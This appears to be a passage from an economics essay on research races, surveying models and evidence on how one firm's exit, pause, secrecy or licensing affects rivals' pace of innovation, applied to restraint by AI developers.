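Kwon (2019), in *Game of Variable Contributions to the Common Good under Uncertainty*, finds a similar weakness in a game that runs over time. Two players can add any amount at any time to a shared stock that tends to decline. One of his examples is general advertising for orange juice, which helps every seller. Identical players can end up contributing gradually, because each hopes the other will contribute. Differences between the players destabilise this equilibrium, and at least one of them then makes immediate lump-sum contributions instead. Real competitors are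 rarely identical, so the symmetric volunteer's dilemma is weak evidence that losing a participant would speed up the race.

Many shared projects depend on the sum of the contributions, and one volunteer is not enough. In 1986, Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian worked out when contributors to such a project replace money that somebody else withdraws. Suppose three people have $12 each, and each tries to maximize the product of the money they keep and the project's total. Each gives $3, so the total is $9. If one stops giving, the other two raise their gifts to $4 each and the total falls to $8, so they replace $2 of the lost $3, or two thirds.

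If the $3 goes to the other two people instead, they have $13.50 each and give $4.50 each, so the total is $9 again. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian proved more generally that moving money among contributors leaves the total unchanged, as long as nobody loses more than they were giving. In this model, then, the others can fully replace a departing contributor's share, but only if they receive the money that person had been giving.

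### Licences and copies

Licensing and imitation are the most common ways for a losing firm to benefit from a rival's discovery. Katz and Shapiro (1987), in *R&D Rivalry with Licensing or Imitation*, modelled two firms racing to develop an innovation that can spread once one of them makes it. They point out that the loser may gain from the discovery, and that conventional results about research races may then not hold.

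They find that industry leaders tend to develop minor innovations, but develop major ones only if imitation is difficult. This fits the prize-gap test, since a firm that expects to copy a breakthrough cheaply has less reason to pay for it. (Imitation also gives the copying firm knowledge for its next project, which the next section takes up.)

Whether licensing raises L depends on how much the loser must pay the winner. Suppose a losing firm can earn 0.7 with the new technology. If it can copy the technology for free, L is 0.7, which is above the tipping point in the example, so the remaining firms would work harder after an exit. If it must pay the winner 0.5 for a licence, L is only 0.2 and V is larger. Losing is then bad news again, even though the loser uses the same technology in both cases.

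Researchers who study licensing agree that fees affect innovation. Katz (1986), in *An Analysis of Cooperative Research and Development*, shows that equilibrium innovation is lower when firms agree to license their discoveries to each other without royalties. Brunner, Letina and Schmutzler (2024), in *Research Joint Ventures*, find that the chance to earn licence fees increases the incentive to innovate when firms do research separately.

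Brunner and colleagues also show that sharing a discovery need not reduce innovation if the firms decide on their research together. In their model, two firms choose which of many possible projects to fund, and only one project will work. In a joint venture they split the costs and both receive the result. If the firms barely compete for customers, the venture is more likely to succeed than two separate programmes. If they compete closely, each has more to gain by getting ahead of the other, and without financial constraints the joint venture does worse than separate research. The effect of a shared prize therefore depends on whether the firms can also decide together how much effort to make, which they can't do if one stops on its own.

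A major discovery may not be shared at all. *On the Licensing of Innovations* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) finds, in an earlier model of two firms, that the winner doesn't license major innovations, although equally efficient firms tend to license minor ones. If so, L is low for breakthroughs, and the winner-takes-all results of the last section apply better to them than to routine improvements.

A loser's payoff can also depend on its own research. Gans and Stern (2000), in *Incumbency and R&D Incentives*, study an established firm and an entrant that could sell it an invention. Where intellectual property rights are weak, the established firm does research partly to strengthen its bargaining position with a successful entrant. If it stopped, it would presumably have to accept worse terms. So even where losing firms do well out of licences, a firm that stopped its research might not do equally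 well.

### Sharing among those who succeed

Sharing a prize among everyone who makes the discovery is different from giving something to those who fail. *Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016) compares two ways to run a research contest when nobody knows whether the innovation is possible. The organiser can give the whole prize to the first contestant to succeed and announce the success immediately, or keep results secret until a deadline and divide the prize equally among everyone who has succeeded by then.

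In the public contest, everyone works at full effort and grows more pessimistic as time passes without a success. Everyone stops when the estimated chance that the innovation is possible falls to c/(λw), where c is the cost of effort, w is the prize and λ is a contestant's success rate when the innovation is possible. In one of the paper's numerical examples, c is 0.4, w is 1 and λ is 1.5, so the contestants begin 95 percent confident that the innovation is possible and give up when their confidence falls to about 27 percent.

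They need about 2.6 years of combined effort to become that pessimistic, if one unit of time is a year. Three contestants reach that point in 10.5 months and two reach it in 15.8 months. The chance that somebody succeeds is 93 percent in both cases. If one contestant leaves, success is therefore delayed but no less likely, because the others search for longer. During the search, nobody works harder to make up for the missing contestant, so the pass-through is 1.

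In a public contest, a contestant who hears of no success knows that everyone else has failed so far, which is discouraging. If results are secret, somebody may already have succeeded, which would prove that the innovation is possible. Under equal sharing, a late success would still earn part of the prize. Halac and colleagues show that neither secrecy nor sharing alone improves on the public winner-takes-all contest, but the combination can.

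With the same numbers, their formula gives a success probability that falls from 94.8 to 94.7 percent when one of three contestants leaves. When one of ten leaves, the probability rises from 93.6 to 93.7 percent, because each of the others can expect a larger share and keeps going for longer. These differences are tiny, but they show that the direction of the effect can depend on how many firms there are.

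In both contests, a firm that never succeeds gets nothing, so one that stops early can't benefit from the others' work. Most shared prizes in industry are less strict, because a firm can benefit from another firm's discovery by buying or copying the finished technology.

### A prize that grows when a rival leaves

So far the prize has stayed the same when a firm left the race, but it can grow if that firm also stops selling its products. The remaining firms then have more customers, so a better product or a cheaper process is worth more to them. In 1991 Flavio Delbono and Vincenzo Denicolò modeled a patent race among firms that also compete to sell in the same market. They found that each firm's research can fall as the number of firms rises, contrary to Lee and Wilde's result. An exit can therefore lead the remaining firms to do more research, even when losers gain nothing from the winner's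 success.

In one example, three firms sell an identical product, each chooses how much to produce, and demand falls in a straight line as the price rises. The discovery would lower the winner's unit cost by a fifth of the gap between the highest price any buyer would pay and the present cost. Payoffs are changes from today's profits, scaled so that the winner gains 1. Each loser loses 0.23 because it has to compete with a lower-cost producer.

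With two sellers instead of three, each sells more, so lower costs save the winner more money. The winner's gain rises to 1.09 and the loser's loss to 0.41, so the prize gap grows from 1.23 to 1.50. With the usual research costs and discount rate, each remaining firm raises its hazard rate slightly, from 0.985 to 1.009, and the pass-through is 0.95.

If the third firm instead stops its research but keeps selling, there are still three sellers, so the prize gap doesn't change. The two firms still in the race slow down to 0.834 each, and the pass-through is 1.31. A firm that wants to slow a race of this kind does better to stop research and keep its customers than to close altogether.

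The size of the discovery also matters. If the discovery reduced costs so much that the winner could take the whole market, the winner's future profit wouldn't depend on how many firms it had beaten. An exit would still raise the remaining firms' present profits, so they would have more to lose by replacing the old technology. This is Arrow's replacement effect, described earlier for a monopolist. In the example, with a cost reduction five times as large, the pass-through is 1.30 even if the departing firm leaves the market completely.

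In *Sequential innovation, patent policy, and the dynamics of the replacement effect*, Parra (2019) builds Arrow's effect into a series of patent races and shows that patent law can extend it to firms with no profits to protect. The firm with the best technology earns a profit until its patent expires or another firm overtakes it. If a court finds that a newcomer's invention infringes the old patent, the newcomer must compensate the leader it beat for lost profits. When such payments are likely enough, followers do less research than the leader at every point in the patent's life, whereas Arrow's effect alone would make them do more.

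### Intel without AMD

The best-known attempt to measure such effects in a real industry is *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (Goettler and Gordon, 2011), which studies personal computer processors. Intel and AMD together held 95 percent of that market. The paper concludes that the best available chip would have improved 4.2 percent faster if Intel had never faced AMD.

Goettler and Gordon couldn't observe Intel without AMD, so they built a model of the industry and fitted it to quarterly data from 1993 to 2004. In the model, both firms set prices and research budgets every quarter. Research produces improvements at random, and a firm is more likely to succeed if it spends more or is behind. Buyers decide whether to replace their chip now or wait for a better or cheaper one. Goettler and Gordon set buyers' preferences and the productivity of each firm's research so that the model's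 averages, including prices, market shares and rates of improvement, resembled the real ones. They then removed AMD and simulated the industry 10,000 times.

| Industry in the model | Improvements to the best chip per quarter | Average price | Research spending per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel and AMD | 0.599 | $194 | $830 million |
| Intel alone | 0.624 | $297 | $1,672 million |
| Two firms as strong as Intel | 0.501 | $147 | $652 million |

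At these rates, an improvement arrives about every 5.0 months with AMD and every 4.8 months without it. The pass-through is therefore negative, but the change in pace is small, even though Intel alone spends twice as much on research as the two firms do together. Consumers still lose about $12 billion a year without AMD because prices rise by half.

In the earlier race model, a firm that loses its last rival slows down sharply because only impatience makes it hurry. In Goettler and Gordon's model, Intel still has to compete with the chips it has already sold. Processors don't wear out, and 82 percent of computer purchases in 2004 were replacements, so Intel would have few buyers without a better chip to offer. As a monopolist, it can also charge more for each upgrade, so an improvement earns it more. Competition reduces that reward, which is why progress in the table is slowest when Intel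 faces an equal.

The result depends on these features of the market. Two firms would innovate faster than a monopolist if enough new customers were arriving who had never owned a computer, because the monopolist could sell to them without improving its chips as quickly. Two firms would also innovate faster if buyers cared a great deal about quality and little about price, although the estimated preferences are far from that case. Two equally strong firms would innovate faster than a monopolist, by up to 11 percent, if a lagging firm benefited much less from the leader's advances than the data suggest, but still enough to stay in the race.

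The result also depends on how firms are assumed to set prices. When Goettler and Gordon assume that firms ignore how today's sales reduce tomorrow's demand, the industry improves slightly faster with AMD than without it, at 0.447 improvements per quarter against 0.438. Because the 4.2 percent estimate changes sign under this assumption, it is better evidence that AMD made little difference to the pace than that AMD slowed Intel down.

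Goettler and Gordon removed AMD from the market entirely, but a firm that practises restraint may well stop developing new chips and go on selling its old ones. One of their theoretical variants comes close to this case. In it, two equally strong firms learn nothing from each other, and a firm that falls far enough behind gives up research but stays in the market. Its old products still hold down the leader's prices, while the leader no longer has to worry about being overtaken. The leader's rate then falls below 0.5 improvements per quarter, compared with the 0.624 that Intel achieves alone.

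## When firms learn from one another's research

In most of the races discussed so far, a firm's research helped nobody else until the firm made the discovery. But real researchers publish papers, change jobs and take apart competitors' products, so one firm's research can help another make progress without payment. Economists call this a knowledge spillover.

When a firm leaves the race, spillovers affect its rivals' progress in two opposite ways. The rivals can no longer learn from new research by that firm, so they progress more slowly with the same effort. But they had been spending less than they might have, because some of their results would leak to that firm. After it leaves, less of their work leaks to competitors, so they may spend more.

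### The lessons that stop

Suppose three firms each put in an effort of e, and each also gains a quarter of every rival's effort. Each firm then has a hazard rate of e + 0.25 × 2e = 1.5e, for a total of 4.5e. If one firm stops, each of the others learns from one rival instead of two, so its rate drops to 1.25e and the total drops to 2.5e. Removing a third of the effort therefore cuts the total hazard rate by 44 percent.

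If the expected wait was 20 months at the start of the race, the firm's exit lengthens it to 36 months, compared with 30 without spillovers. The remaining firms work exactly as hard as before, so the whole increase is a direct effect of losing the firm's own chances of success and the help it gave the others.

If n firms each put in effort e and also gain a share s of every rival's effort, the total is ne(1 + (n − 1)s). When ten firms each learn a quarter of every rival's work, one firm's exit removes 17 percent of the total, compared with 10 percent if they learned nothing from each other. When three firms learn everything from each other, one exit removes 56 percent.

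In these calculations, whatever a firm learns adds to its own, separate chance of success. But a leaked result can also lead a firm to abandon an idea that nobody else was trying. The firms then duplicate each other's work, as in the earlier example with a standard line of research, and losing one of them matters less.

### Why leaks discourage research

Michael Spence showed in 1984 that firms have less reason to look for cheaper production methods if their rivals can use the results. He also pointed out that such spillovers make a given improvement cheaper for the industry, since fewer firms have to pay for the same knowledge.

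Both effects appear if we add spillovers to Lee and Wilde's pay-as-you-go model. With V, W and L as before, the first-order condition becomes

c′(e) = (V − W) − (n − 1)s(W − L).

The last term is new. A unit of effort now also raises each rival's hazard rate by s, and if a rival wins, the firm exchanges W for L. When losing is bad news, teaching rivals is therefore a cost of doing research. (When losing is good news, the term changes sign, and the firm would rather help them.)

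The table uses the running example, with nothing for the losers. One of three firms leaves, and the others adjust.

| Share of each rival's effort gained | Effort of each of three firms | Effort of each of two firms | Expected wait before and after the exit | Wait after the exit if effort had not changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.809 | 0.696 | 4.9 and 8.6 months | 7.4 months |
| 0.25 | 0.617 | 0.545 | 4.3 and 8.8 months | 7.8 months |
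| 0.5 | 0.427 | 0.400 | 4.7 and 10.0 months | 9.4 months |
| 0.75 | 0.248 | 0.270 | 6.4 and 12.7 months | 13.8 months |
| 1 | 0.109 | 0.167 | 12.2 and 18.0 months | 27.5 months |

When firms learn a quarter of each other's work, each puts in about a quarter less effort than it would if they learned nothing from each other. The discovery still comes slightly sooner, because what they learn more than makes up for the lost effort. When firms learn all of each other's work, hardly any of them want to pay for research, and the race is slow.

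In the example, when one of the three firms exits, the other two reduce their effort if the share of research that spills over to rivals is below about 0.64. Above that, they work harder, because each now gives its results away to one rival instead of two. The extra effort never fully makes up for the loss of the third firm, and even with complete spillovers, the exit lengthens the wait for the technology by almost half.

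Spillovers can increase because firms obtain more of their rivals' research or because that research becomes more useful to them. *Cost-Reducing and Demand-Creating R&D with Spillovers* (Levin and Reiss, 1989) separates the two. In the simplest version of its model, firms spend less on research relative to sales when more of it leaks, but they spend more when the leaked knowledge becomes more useful, because it makes their own research more productive.

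Levin and Reiss estimated the model using data on 116 lines of business in American manufacturing and a survey of research executives. They estimated that a dollar of a rival's research on production methods gave a firm access to just over 20 cents' worth of knowledge, compared with 12 cents' worth for research on products. The one-quarter figure in the worked example is therefore not far-fetched, but neither estimate was precise enough to rule out zero.

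Stronger evidence comes from *Identifying Technology Spillovers*, by Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen, which tries to separate what a firm gains from others' research from what it loses to competitors. Using a large panel of American companies, they identified which firms worked on similar technology from their patents, and which competed for the same customers from their sales. Because these were often different firms, they could examine how each group's research affected a company's market value, patents, productivity and own research spending.

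"Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry", published in 2013, estimates that society gains between two and three times as much from a firm's research as the firm itself does. Earlier versions of the paper also found that research by product-market rivals is on average a strategic complement, meaning that a firm tends to do more research when its rivals do more. If so, competitors would tend to ease off when one of them stops. However, competitors may raise their budgets together simply because their market has become more promising. The finding is also an average over many industries, few of which resemble a race between three firms.

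In 1994, Iain Cockburn and Rebecca Henderson studied something closer to a race, drug discovery, using data on individual research programmes at ten large pharmaceutical companies. If the companies were racing, each should have reacted strongly when a rival increased its spending on the same kind of drug. They found only a weak correlation between rivals' investments once they allowed for scientific developments that affected everyone. Companies also tended to be more successful when their rivals were, whereas in a winner-takes-all race a rival's success would have left less to win.

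For drug discovery, the best guess is that if one company stopped, the others would carry on much as before, but with fewer of its results to build on. Part of the correlation between companies' results could still come from unmeasured scientific progress that helped them all at once.

### Doing research in order to learn

A quarter of a rival's work doesn't simply arrive in the post. Somebody has to read the paper, understand it and get the method to work. Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, therefore assume that firms do research partly to be able to learn from others. In their model,

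knowledge = own research + γ × (θ × rivals' research + research from outside the industry).

Here θ is the share of rivals' research that leaks, and γ is the firm's absorptive capacity, the fraction of available knowledge it can use. Absorptive capacity grows with the firm's own research, so a firm without a laboratory may learn almost nothing from its rivals' papers, even if it has all of them.

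After one firm exits, the remaining firms have another reason to slow down. Firms hire researchers partly to follow what competitors have found, so a researcher is worth a little less when one competitor stops finding things. Aghion and Jaravel, in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, describe the result as a complementarity between firms' research efforts. This complementarity works against firms' incentive to spend more when fewer rivals can use their results. Cohen and Levinthal show that it can be strong enough for spillovers to increase an industry's research.

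*Absorptive Capacity* (1990) explains when to expect firms to do more research because they can learn from their rivals' research. This is more likely if learning is hard, because a firm's own research then makes more difference to what it can absorb, and if a rival's progress does little damage to the firm's profits. A two-firm race for a single prize seems unlikely to meet the second condition, even if the science is difficult.

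They studied 1,719 business units of 318 American firms from 1975 to 1977. They combined each unit's research spending with a survey in which laboratory managers rated how much different sciences and outside sources contributed to progress in their industry. Using regressions, they confirmed that the character of learning changes how research spending responds to spillovers and outside knowledge. However, the data compare industries and include no experiment in which a rival stops, so they support the mechanism more than any particular estimate of how much one firm's restraint changes its rivals' research.

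A firm that pauses its research may also lose absorptive capacity, so it can't necessarily catch up after a year by reading the papers it missed. *Absorptive Capacity* describes a self-reinforcing cycle in which a firm that does little research overlooks new opportunities and therefore continues to do little. When calculators changed from electromechanical to electronic parts, a number of manufacturers left the industry. A pause could turn into a withdrawal in the same way. To avoid this, a firm would have to keep some researchers at work, and quite a lot of them in a fast-moving field.

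### When each invention builds on the last

Losing one firm slows the race more if each discovery is the starting point for the next. In *Sequential innovation, patents, and imitation*, Bessen and Maskin (2009) model a series of inventions in which nobody can attempt the next one until somebody has made the previous one. Their examples come from software, where Lotus 1-2-3 built on the VisiCalc spreadsheet and Microsoft's Excel built on Lotus.

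If only one of the two firms does research, it finds the next invention with probability p₁. If both do, the probability that at least one finds it is p₂, which is higher than p₁ because the firms follow different lines of research, but less than twice as high. If neither finds it, the series of inventions ends.

Suppose p₁ is 0.6 and the firms succeed or fail independently, so p₂ is 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. If one firm exits, the chance of success for a single invention falls from 84 to 60 percent. For the series, the expected number of further inventions is p/(1 − p), which falls from 5.25 to 1.5. Halving the effort therefore reduces the expected number of further inventions by more than two thirds.

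Both firms can contribute in this way only if each is free to build on the other's latest success, so imitation can speed up progress even though it reduces the reward for each invention. The prospect of later inventions also offsets some of the inventor's loss from imitation. Suppose an imitated inventor keeps half of an invention's value, and research is equally likely to be free or to cost c. When research costs c, a firm that could wait and imitate its competitor will do the research itself only if a one-off invention is worth more than 8.3c. In a series, each invention needs to be worth only 2.3c, because research also raises the chance of later inventions that the firm can profit from.

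Some firms seem to welcome imitators. Bessen and Maskin mention that Apple, then the leader in personal computers, greeted IBM's first model in 1981 with full-page advertisements that began "Welcome, IBM. Seriously." They also cite a natural experiment in the United States, where courts greatly strengthened software patents in the 1980s and 1990s. The firms that obtained most of these patents then reduced their research spending relative to sales. Many other things changed in software during those years, so this is mainly evidence against the idea that stronger protection was bound to produce more research.

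The argument depends on inventors having some protection from imitation. If anyone could copy an invention immediately and without special skills, its price would fall until the inventor earned nothing. Bessen and Maskin therefore assume that competitors need specialised capital or knowledge to enter, and note that a delay before imitation would also protect the inventor.

The effect of a firm's exit depends partly on what it does with its patents. In the model, a patent is broad enough to block the next invention unless its owner grants a licence, and licence negotiations can fail because the owner doesn't know how much the other firm expects to earn. A firm that stopped its own research could therefore hold up everyone else's by enforcing its patents. If it gave up the patents, the others could at least continue from where it had left off.

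### Stopping research, publication or release

A firm can hold back its research, its papers or its products, and each choice affects its rivals differently. The table below uses the same three firms as before, which start with an expected wait of 20 months and each gain a quarter of every rival's effort. It assumes that half of this learning comes from publications and half from products, and that everyone else's effort stays fixed.

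| What one of the three firms does | Total hazard rate per year | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|
| Carries on as before | 0.60 | 20 months |
| Keeps researching, stops either publishing or releasing | 0.57 | 21 months |
| Keeps researching, stops both | 0.53 | 22.5 months |
| Stops research | 0.33 | 36 months |
| Stops research and publishes everything it has | 0.60 for a year, then 0.33 | 29 months |

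In the last row, the firm's unpublished results help each rival for one year as much as taking over the firm's entire former effort would, so the pace doesn't drop at all during that year. A firm that stops because it wants to delay the technology would defeat much of its purpose by giving those results away.

Secrecy lengthens the expected wait only slightly in the table, and even less once the firms react. In the Lee and Wilde example with spillovers of a quarter, a firm that kept all its results to itself would raise its effort from 0.617 to 0.719, because its results would no longer help its rivals. The rivals would be worse off and would raise their effort too, to 0.675. The expected wait would grow from 4.3 months to only 4.4, compared with 4.9 if no firm had reacted.

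Firms can't always sell an innovation and keep it secret. Anton and Yao (2004) point out in *Little patents and big secrets* that using an innovation commonly discloses some of the knowledge behind it, and that imitators draw conclusions from what they see. Holding back a product therefore protects its design and can also keep rivals from finding out how large an advance the firm has made.

If a firm stops research but keeps selling, its rivals face a competitor that no longer innovates. The economist Marco Ceccagnoli finds that a larger proportion of such competitors leads a firm to invest more in reducing its costs and makes imitation less discouraging. He tested his model on a 1994 survey of American industrial research. In the earlier example, by contrast, rivals slowed down when the third firm stopped research and kept its customers, but firms in that example could not copy one another.

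Research can also change direction instead of stopping. Aghion and Jaravel describe work on climate policy by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, who argue that rich countries could redirect their own research towards clean technology. Poorer countries, which mostly imitate, would then have better clean technology to copy, so the rich countries would influence them without an agreement. Aghion and Jaravel add that with free trade, dirty production could move to the countries that had not acted.

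The remaining firms may also change the timing of their disclosures. *Patent Rights and Innovation Disclosure* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2016) models a firm that has made a breakthrough and can either patent it at once or keep improving it in secret. Waiting makes the invention more valuable, but a rival may patent first. With more rivals, firms fear this more and disclose sooner.

As a simplified example, suppose the invention's value grows by the same amount every year, the discount rate is 10 percent, and each rival patents first at a rate of 0.2 a year, which would leave the firm with nothing. The firm does best to wait two years before patenting if it has two rivals, and three years and four months if it has one. A rival's exit would therefore delay disclosure and what other firms learn from it, although each disclosed invention would be better developed.

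Hopenhayn and Squintani fitted their full model to American seed breeding in the late 1980s. They found that breeders patented too early, and that the best research time for society would have been 43 percent longer. Weakening patents until the industry could support only two firms instead of four would have raised welfare by 46 percent, through better seeds rather than earlier ones. Nobody can directly observe how fast an unpatented seed improves, so they chose a rate that made the model match other data.

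### What an exit tells the others

When a firm leaves a race, its rivals may conclude that the project won't work, that it is dangerous, or just that this firm has better things to do. Each conclusion affects their effort differently.

*Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty* (Choi, 1991) introduced the idea that firms learn from a rival's success. When a rival completes an early stage, a firm is further behind and less likely to win. But it also learns that the problem may be easier than it thought, which can encourage it to continue. Choi suggests that this might explain why firms sometimes shelve an innovation instead of using it.

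Bad news builds up more slowly. In Malueg and Tsutsui's *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning* (1997), firms lose confidence while nobody succeeds, as in the research contests of the last section, but they scale back their research as they do and may give up. At a given level of confidence, each firm tends to do more research when it has more competitors. Confidence also depends on the number of competitors, though, because failures by five firms are more discouraging than failures by two. After one firm exits, each remaining firm may do less research at first but persist for longer, so whether the exit lowers or raises its effort can change over time.

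A firm's exit is more informative if that firm knew something the others didn't. *Startups and Upstarts* (Awaya and Krishna, 2019) studies a race between an established firm and a startup, neither of which knows whether an innovation is feasible. Each has private evidence about its feasibility, and the established firm's evidence is more reliable. Each firm can see when the other quits, and quitting is final.

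Suppose a project has a 50 percent prior chance of being feasible, and the established firm's indication is right 80 percent of the time and the startup's 60 percent. Research is worthwhile as long as the chance is above 22 percent. If the established firm's indication is bad, it puts the chance at 20 percent and quits at once. A startup with a good indication initially puts the chance at 60 percent, but lowers it to 27 percent when it sees the established firm quit, which is just enough to continue. If a feasible project succeeds at a rate of one a year, the startup gives up after another three and a half months without success. Had the established firm stayed, the startup would have raised its estimate to 86 percent, and both firms would have been prepared to search for about 18 months.

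When the established firm exits, the race loses all of that firm's effort and most of the startup's, but the startup can still win alone. Awaya and Krishna show that the less informed startup can win more often overall than the established firm, because it learns easily from its rival, while the established firm doesn't find it worthwhile to wait and learn from the startup.

A real example is a new kind of television screen that seemed very promising around 2006. The main competitors were Sony and a joint venture of Canon and Toshiba. Sony publicly abandoned the technology in 2009, and other firms soon followed. They may have learned from Sony's decision, or they may have decided independently after seeing the same disappointing results.

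Joshua Krieger's 2021 study of drug development helps separate the effects of learning from those of competition. He compared how often companies dropped a project before and after a competitor's project failed, using projects less closely related to the failure as a comparison group. Companies became more likely to drop a project after a competitor's failure, and more than twice as likely when the failed drug was aimed at the same market and used the same technology. If they mainly cared about competition, the failure should have made them more willing to continue.

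In drug development, news of a competitor's failure therefore seems to discourage firms more than the reduced competition encourages them, which means a pass-through above 1. But a failed drug trial is evidence about biology. A firm that drops a promising project for strategic or ethical reasons provides no such evidence, so rivals who know its reasons have little cause to do the same.

If the firm stops because its results frighten it, its decision may even encourage rivals. They learn that the technology works well enough to be frightening, and Choi's "If you can do that, why not me?" applies. Whether they also take the danger seriously for themselves depends on how they would share in the harm.

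A firm's fear that it has fallen behind can affect its research as much as what its rival discloses. Song and Zhao (2018), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*, model two firms that must solve an early stage, which may be impossible, before they can develop a product. A firm discloses the solution if it finds it quickly. If it finds it later, it keeps quiet and hopes the other firm will give up. A firm that has found nothing for long enough quits, partly because it suspects that its silent rival is already ahead. When the early stage is probably solvable and research is expensive, both firms can give up so early that one firm working alone would be more likely to complete the project. In that case, one firm's exit can slow research at first but make eventual success more likely.

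### How knowledge moves between AI developers

AI developers learn from each other through papers, released models, hiring and news that something has worked. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that so much knowledge spreads this way that a leader who accelerates often helps its competitors catch up. If they are right, a leader who stops should also slow its competitors.

In 2017, Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Developers have since become more guarded about their research. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun waiting six months before releasing generative AI papers it considered strategic.

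Firms also learn from the models their competitors release. The Chinese developer DeepSeek built smaller versions of its R1 model on Llama, which Meta had made freely available. Meta in turn reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had achieved its results.

Through distillation, a developer can learn from a competitor's model without having a copy of it. The developer puts questions to the model and trains its own on the answers. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's account of campaigns by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax that used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic is an interested party, but campaigns of this size suggest that some competitors value its models' answers highly. If a developer stopped training new models but kept selling its old ones, competitors could still distill those, although what they learned would gradually go out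 of date. If it stopped releasing new models, competitors couldn't distill them, even if it continued its research.

Researchers take knowledge with them when they change employers. In the summer of 2025, Meta hired a number of people from OpenAI, including some who had worked on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. (What happens to the staff of a developer that stops altogether is a different question, since they are then all looking for work at once.)

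The o1 model is also the clearest example of a spillover in which competitors benefit from the news that something works. Researchers had long suspected that a language model would do better if it used more computing power on each answer. OpenAI said little about how o1 worked when it released the model in September 2024, but competitors now knew that the approach could succeed. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which used the same general approach. Given the short gap, DeepSeek may well have been working on something similar already, so o1 probably helped it choose a direction more than it prompted a new project.

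Arbel and Tokson, legal scholars who argue against the idea of an AI race, rely on individual cases, none of which shows how much later a competitor would have succeeded without the leak. They also mention counterexamples from other fields, such as stealth aircraft and the most advanced machines for printing chips. Firms and governments have kept their leads in these technologies for decades because those leads depend on factories, capital and practical skills that nobody can get from a paper.

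AI development depends on both resources and methods. Arbel and Tokson argue that much of the American lead before o1 came from chips, data and money, and that o1 shifted the contest towards methods, which spread more easily. A competitor that mainly lacks chips would lose little if a laboratory that scales up known methods stopped its research, but it would lose more if that laboratory had been finding new ones.

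## Whether the firm that stops is ahead or behind

People who discuss restraint by a single AI developer usually have the leader in mind. Loury's model and Lee and Wilde's can't show whether it matters that the firm holding back is the leader, because past research gives a firm no advantage in either model, so no firm is ever ahead. Drew Fudenberg and three co-authors point out in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that such a contest isn't really a race.

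A firm can have a lead only if progress accumulates. The leader is the firm that has progressed furthest, and its lead over a follower is the time the follower needs to reach the leader's present position.

### The pause or the lead, whichever is shorter

Suppose two firms follow the same path at the same speed, and one is six months ahead. If the leader pauses for three months, the frontier stands still for three months. The leader then carries on as before, with the follower only three months behind, and every later advance comes three months late.

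If the leader pauses for twelve months, the follower reaches the old frontier after six months and starts to push it forward. Every later advance comes six months late, and the former leader is six months behind when it resumes.

To get the general rule, measure progress in months of work. When a pause of length P begins, the leader is at position 0 and a follower with a lag of L is at −L. At a later date t, the leader has reached t − P and the follower t − L. The frontier is the higher of the two, t − min(P, L), when it would otherwise have been at t. So if followers keep their pace,

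delay = the pause or the lead, whichever is shorter.

If the leading firm withdraws permanently, it delays the frontier by its whole lead over the nearest follower, as in the earlier example of three firms on the same path. A pause by a follower, or by one of two firms tied for the lead, causes no delay.

A firm's pauses can delay the frontier by no more than its lead in total. If the firm is six months ahead, two three-month pauses delay the frontier by six months and leave the firm level with its rival, so a third pause would cause no further delay.

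The rule changes if the leader is ahead because it is faster. Suppose the follower works at half the leader's speed and needs six months to reach the leader's current position. If the leader pauses for twelve months, the follower spends the first six catching up and the next six on work that would have taken the leader three. After the leader returns, it needs another six months to retake the lead. From then on, every advance comes a year late, although the lead was only six months. The delay would also be longer than the lead if the follower had been learning from the leader, because the follower would slow down during the pause.

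### Catching up after a pause

So far we have assumed that a paused firm resumes exactly where it stopped. But chips improve and others publish research during the pause, so the firm may be able to skip some of the work it missed.

AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, compares two simple possibilities in *Cruxes for overhang*. If an AI laboratory stops doing bigger training runs and later resumes, its capabilities might grow at the old rate from where they left off, or they might jump to where they would have been without the pause. AI Impacts expects something in between.

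The next table returns to two equally fast firms with a six-month gap between them.

| When the leader resumes | After a three-month pause | After a twelve-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| It continues from where it stopped | Later advances come 3 months late, and its lead is 3 months | Later advances come 6 months late, and it is 6 months behind |
| It quickly recovers half the lost ground | Later advances come 1.5 months late, and its lead is 4.5 months | Later advances come 6 months late, and the firms are level |
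| It quickly recovers all the lost ground | Later advances come on time, and its lead is 6 months | Later advances come on time, and its lead is 6 months |

If a firm can catch up completely, a pause costs it little and also delays little. The frontier is late only while the pause lasts. A firm can't therefore argue both that a pause would ruin its position for good and that the technology would soon be back on schedule because the firm itself would catch up. (It could still argue that its rivals would keep the technology on schedule.)

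In the bottom right cell, the frontier also jumps forward by six months when the leader returns. AI Impacts considers sudden progress worse for safety than smooth progress because laboratories and governments have less time to adapt to each level of capability. It thinks time is most valuable shortly before AI systems become very dangerous, so a pause followed by a jump would do the most harm then.

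One of AI Impacts' tests is how much weaker than GPT-4 a model of the same size would have been if someone had trained it in 2018. If it would have been only slightly weaker, most of the progress since then came from scale, and a paused laboratory could catch up by going straight to a much larger model. Another test is whether a laboratory could train such a model quickly without wasting most of the computing power.

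A laboratory that pauses seems unlikely to catch up completely, partly because a large training run presumably goes better if the laboratory did one a tenth as large the year before. AI Impacts also lists ways in which progress leads to more progress. Better models bring in revenue and investment, attract researchers, provide data about how people use them, and help with the research. A paused laboratory misses some of these benefits.

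How much progress a firm misses depends on what it has paused. A laboratory that stops only its largest training runs can keep buying chips and testing ideas on small models, so it should recover much faster than one that has dismissed its researchers. AI Impacts doubts that a good historical example exists to settle the matter, because the technology would need something like training compute that grew steadily until an outside event interrupted its growth.

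### When the follower gives up

The pause-or-lead rule assumes that followers keep their pace, but a follower may decide that it has no chance and leave.

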